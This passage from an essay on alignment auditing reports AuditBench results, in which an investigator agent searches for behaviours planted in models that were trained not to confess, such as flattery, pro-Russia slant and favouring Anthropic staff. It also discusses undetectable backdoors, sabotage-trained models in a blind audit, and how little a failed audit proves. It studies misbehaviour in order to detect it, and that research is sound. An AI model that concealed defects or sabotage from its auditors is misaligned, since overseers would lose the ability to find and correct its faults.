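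Human teams are scarce, and they can't play the same auditing game twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent won the game set by Marks and colleagues 42% of the time when the findings of many investigations were pooled. Single investigations did much worse.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of such games, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models in total.

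The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and it won if any of its ten final guesses was right. It won 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool has a helper model write many openings of ordinary text, which the target continues outside the usual chat format.

The agent's success differed greatly between the two ways of planting. With the best tool, it won 87% or 83% of its games against models trained on documents, depending on how they had learned not to confess. Its overall win rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% against models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

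Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less than one might expect. They improved on chat for the easiest group of models but made results slightly worse for models with the stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, caused it to admit to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

Some defects were hard to find without the right method. The agent rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's staff by chatting with the target, since it had no reason to claim to work there. When a tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the tool made the model produce its own activation pattern.

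### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

Planted defects may be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a network's internal activity, whereas a defect that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. The investigator in a game also knows that a defect exists, and a referee who knows the answer checks its ten guesses. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether a defect exists and has to judge the guesses with no answer to check them against.

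On the other hand, nobody trains a model to conceal natural defects such as the goblins or calculator hacking. These defects are visible in ordinary conversations, and the auditor only has to recognize them as odd. Most of the models with planted defects had to be trained to hide them because they otherwise disclosed the defects too readily for the audit to be a challenge.

I think the more serious difference is that a person had to imagine every planted defect. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are things that safety researchers worry about, and the agent trying to find them is a language model that has read a lot of what safety researchers write. Its success rate may be a poor measure of its ability to find a defect that neither it nor the researchers would think of.

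Cryptographers have proved that if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a network can plant a defect that only a secret kind of input triggers and that no efficient test of the network's answers can find. Nearly all cryptographers believe that such signatures exist.

### Removing a defect without finding it

A defender may not need to find a hidden defect. An old technique called *self-correction* is an example. Suppose a function should add three whole numbers from 0 to 999, with the total wrapping around to 0 after 999. Someone has tampered with it so that it gives wrong answers for one list in 10,000, and [4, 6, 8] may be one of those lists.

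To find the total of [4, 6, 8] without giving the function that list, a tester can pick a random list, say [510, 37, 922], and add the two item by item to get [514, 43, 930]. The tester then asks the function for the totals of the random list and the combined list, which are 469 and 487 modulo 1000, and subtracts to get the correct answer, 18. Each of the two lists given to the function was equally likely to be any list, so the chance that either was a bad one is at most 2 in 10,000, however the saboteur chose the bad lists. With three random lists and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about one in eight million.

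This protects against a rare defect that nobody has located, but not against a common one. For example, a function that skips the last item returns 547 and 557 for the same two lists, a difference of 10 instead of 18. The method also relies on a metamorphic relation, which here is that totals add up. Cryptographers have extended the idea to some learned models whose right answers follow a simple enough formula.

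For a chatbot there are only rough equivalents. A developer can retrain it on good examples, or have another program reword each prompt before the model reads it. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned answers reappeared when a question had code-like formatting, so removing the formatting would presumably have prevented most of them, even if nobody knew why they occurred. Rewording would not fix a defect that depends on the subject of the question.

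Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a learned component well enough to keep faults out of it, so they would surround it with simpler guards that need only weak assumptions about what is inside it. They concede that a guard can detect an error only if someone has defined the safety requirement well, and that guards for a self-driving car may themselves need learned components to perceive the road.

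### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an audit finds nothing. Let h be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden defect, and d the probability that the audit would find it if it were there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a defect remains:

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h).

| Search that found nothing | Detection rate d | Defect remains, if h was 50% | Defect remains, if h was 10% |
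|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's best tool, easiest group of models | 86.6% | 12% | 1.5% |
| AuditBench's best tool, all models | 58.0% | 30% | 4.5% |
| average over all tools, hardest group | 22.2% | 44% | 8% |
| a million replayed conversations, for a failure that occurs once in ten million | 9.5% | 48% | 9% |

So a search that finds nothing is always some evidence that the defect is absent, but in the lower rows of the table that evidence is very weak. It would be weaker still if the audit raised false alarms, because a clean model would then be less likely to pass. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the 30% in the table becomes 34%.

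AuditBench can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted defect. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a blind audit that includes two clean models, along with three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work but had not taught to hide it. Even a perfect score on these five models would leave the detection and false-alarm rates very uncertain. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, catching all three sabotaging models would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing both clean models would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

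Repeating the audit helps if the failures are independent. Ten failed searches at a detection rate of 22.2% would then lower the probability of a defect from 50% to 7.5%. But the failures are not independent, because some defects are easier to find than others. With chat alone, Sheshadri's agent found a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. If an audit always finds some kinds of defect and never finds others, ten searches provide no more evidence than one. The case of Anthropic's staff suggests that changing the tool is better than repeating the search.

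The relevant detection rate is for whatever defect the model might really have. Suppose auditors would not recognise half of all possible hidden defects if they saw them. An audit that finds every defect in the other half has a detection rate of 50%, so finding nothing lowers a 50% suspicion of a hidden defect only to 33%. Nobody knows the true share of defects that auditors would not recognise, and running more games with planted defects won't measure it, because someone has to think of a defect before planting it.
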